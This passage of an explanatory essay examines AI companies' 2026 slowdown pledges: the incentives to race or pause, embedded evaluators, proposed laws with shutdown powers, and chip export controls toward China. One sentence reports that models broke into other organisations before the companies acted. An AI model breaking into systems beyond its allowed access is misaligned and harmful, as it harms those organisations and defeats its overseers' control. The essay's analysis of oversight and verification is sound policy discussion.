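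Whether a company will stop also depends on how it rates its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does, stopping is a bad bet. The reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. They would then all race, each believing itself the most careful, though at most one could be right.

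Outside pressure can also change the first table, where racing scores one point more than slowing down in both columns. If a company that breaks an agreement has a chance d of being caught and then loses F points, the temptation to race disappears when d × F is greater than 1. The chance of being caught must exceed 50% if the penalty is 2 points, but only 10% if it is 10 points. If either the penalty or the chance of being caught is zero, the temptation remains.

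### Assessors and laws

Verification, which raises d, was weak in 2026. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost".

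Anthropic's delay is hard to check too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. However, the newsletter infers that some delay did occur, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its October share-sale filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder still to check, because one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities, and the company decides how to classify it.

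Assessors inside the companies are the most direct remedy. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in as well. They could see a training schedule, or notice a new model doing capabilities research on day three. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the access still depends on company policy, which makes the assessors far less independent than the bank examiners they were modeled on. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that the companies are not giving everything they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

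In its study of Anthropic, METR could at least disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. The same right would be valuable for checking a slowdown, because an assessor who could report only whether a company had kept its pledge would still raise d a great deal, without revealing how anyone trains a model.

Companies could also publish figures that outsiders can track over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A real pause in capabilities work should show up in the compute figures.

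Only governments can make F large. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, sets a waiting period, and lets the government block a release or training run that poses an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz supports much of this but suspects that companies could game the risk reports without much difficulty. In Congress, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency shutdown power. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, worries that the Act would permanently override state laws while leaving enforcement to one official, who might not be interested.

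By the end of November, the companies had signed a commitment with the White House to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So F was close to zero for most of what the pledges covered, and d was low. Given the numbers in the first table, a company that kept a costly pledge would have acted against its own interest.

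### Chip export controls as a brake on rivals

An American company that slows down also has to consider its Chinese rivals. Amodei estimates that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead, and he wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. He backs three bills that would tighten these controls. Unlike a pledge, the controls are a brake that one country imposes on another.

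The controls can still make restraint easier for the side that imposes them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following saves them effort because they can train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already tested. If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A shortage of chips also makes it harder for them to catch up during a slowdown, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

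This weakens the most common argument against slowing down, that China would carry on and win. But a lead of 13 or 14 months would cover only the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's proposal for a joint pause of a couple of years with elaborate checks against cheating, and compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set politics aside.

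Export controls make that agreement harder to reach. The *Global Times* treated Amodei's whole plan as a way to keep China down, and a government that believes this has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It also has more reason to smuggle chips or make its own. In September, with the controls in place, the two countries still set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Slowing a rival therefore gives a country time for restraint at home but somewhat reduces the chance of restraint by both sides, and its value depends on whether anyone uses that time.

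### Danger as a cause of restraint

The pledges give some support to the claim that danger produces restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. By early September it had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing". By the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models after its own accidents. Each step was larger than the last, and each followed a bigger scare or better evidence of acceleration. The companies also made real sacrifices. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June.

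The same events also fit a less hopeful account. The companies acted late, only after their models had broken into other organisations, and then gave up little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 going on sale ten days after the first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale. It now answers to public shareholders, and it warned them in its filing that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. An index was adding the stock that day, which makes the rise harder to interpret, but investors evidently didn't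 see six weeks as a serious sacrifice.

The second account fits the size of the pledges better. Restraint that balanced the acceleration would have to grow with it. If AI progress has doubled in pace, as most METR staff concluded it had at Anthropic, a year's progress at the old rate now takes six months, and restraint would need to add about six months to restore the old pace. The 14-day wait adds about one month in total before superintelligence, by the more generous of the two estimates, so the response to danger in 2026 was several times too weak to balance the acceleration.

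The restraint could still grow, and the test is what happens when companies have a lot to lose by waiting. Suppose a rival releases a clearly better model while Anthropic or OpenAI is still waiting for a safeguard. If the company kept waiting until outside assessors confirmed that the safeguard worked, and if its waits got longer as AI did more of the research, the claim that people will supply the opposing force would have passed a hard test. If the company dropped or shortened the wait to catch up, the pledges of 2026 would look like restraint that lasts only while companies have little to lose by it. Anthropic's training run may give an early hint in January, provided the assessors can say whether the company met its own standard before the run started.
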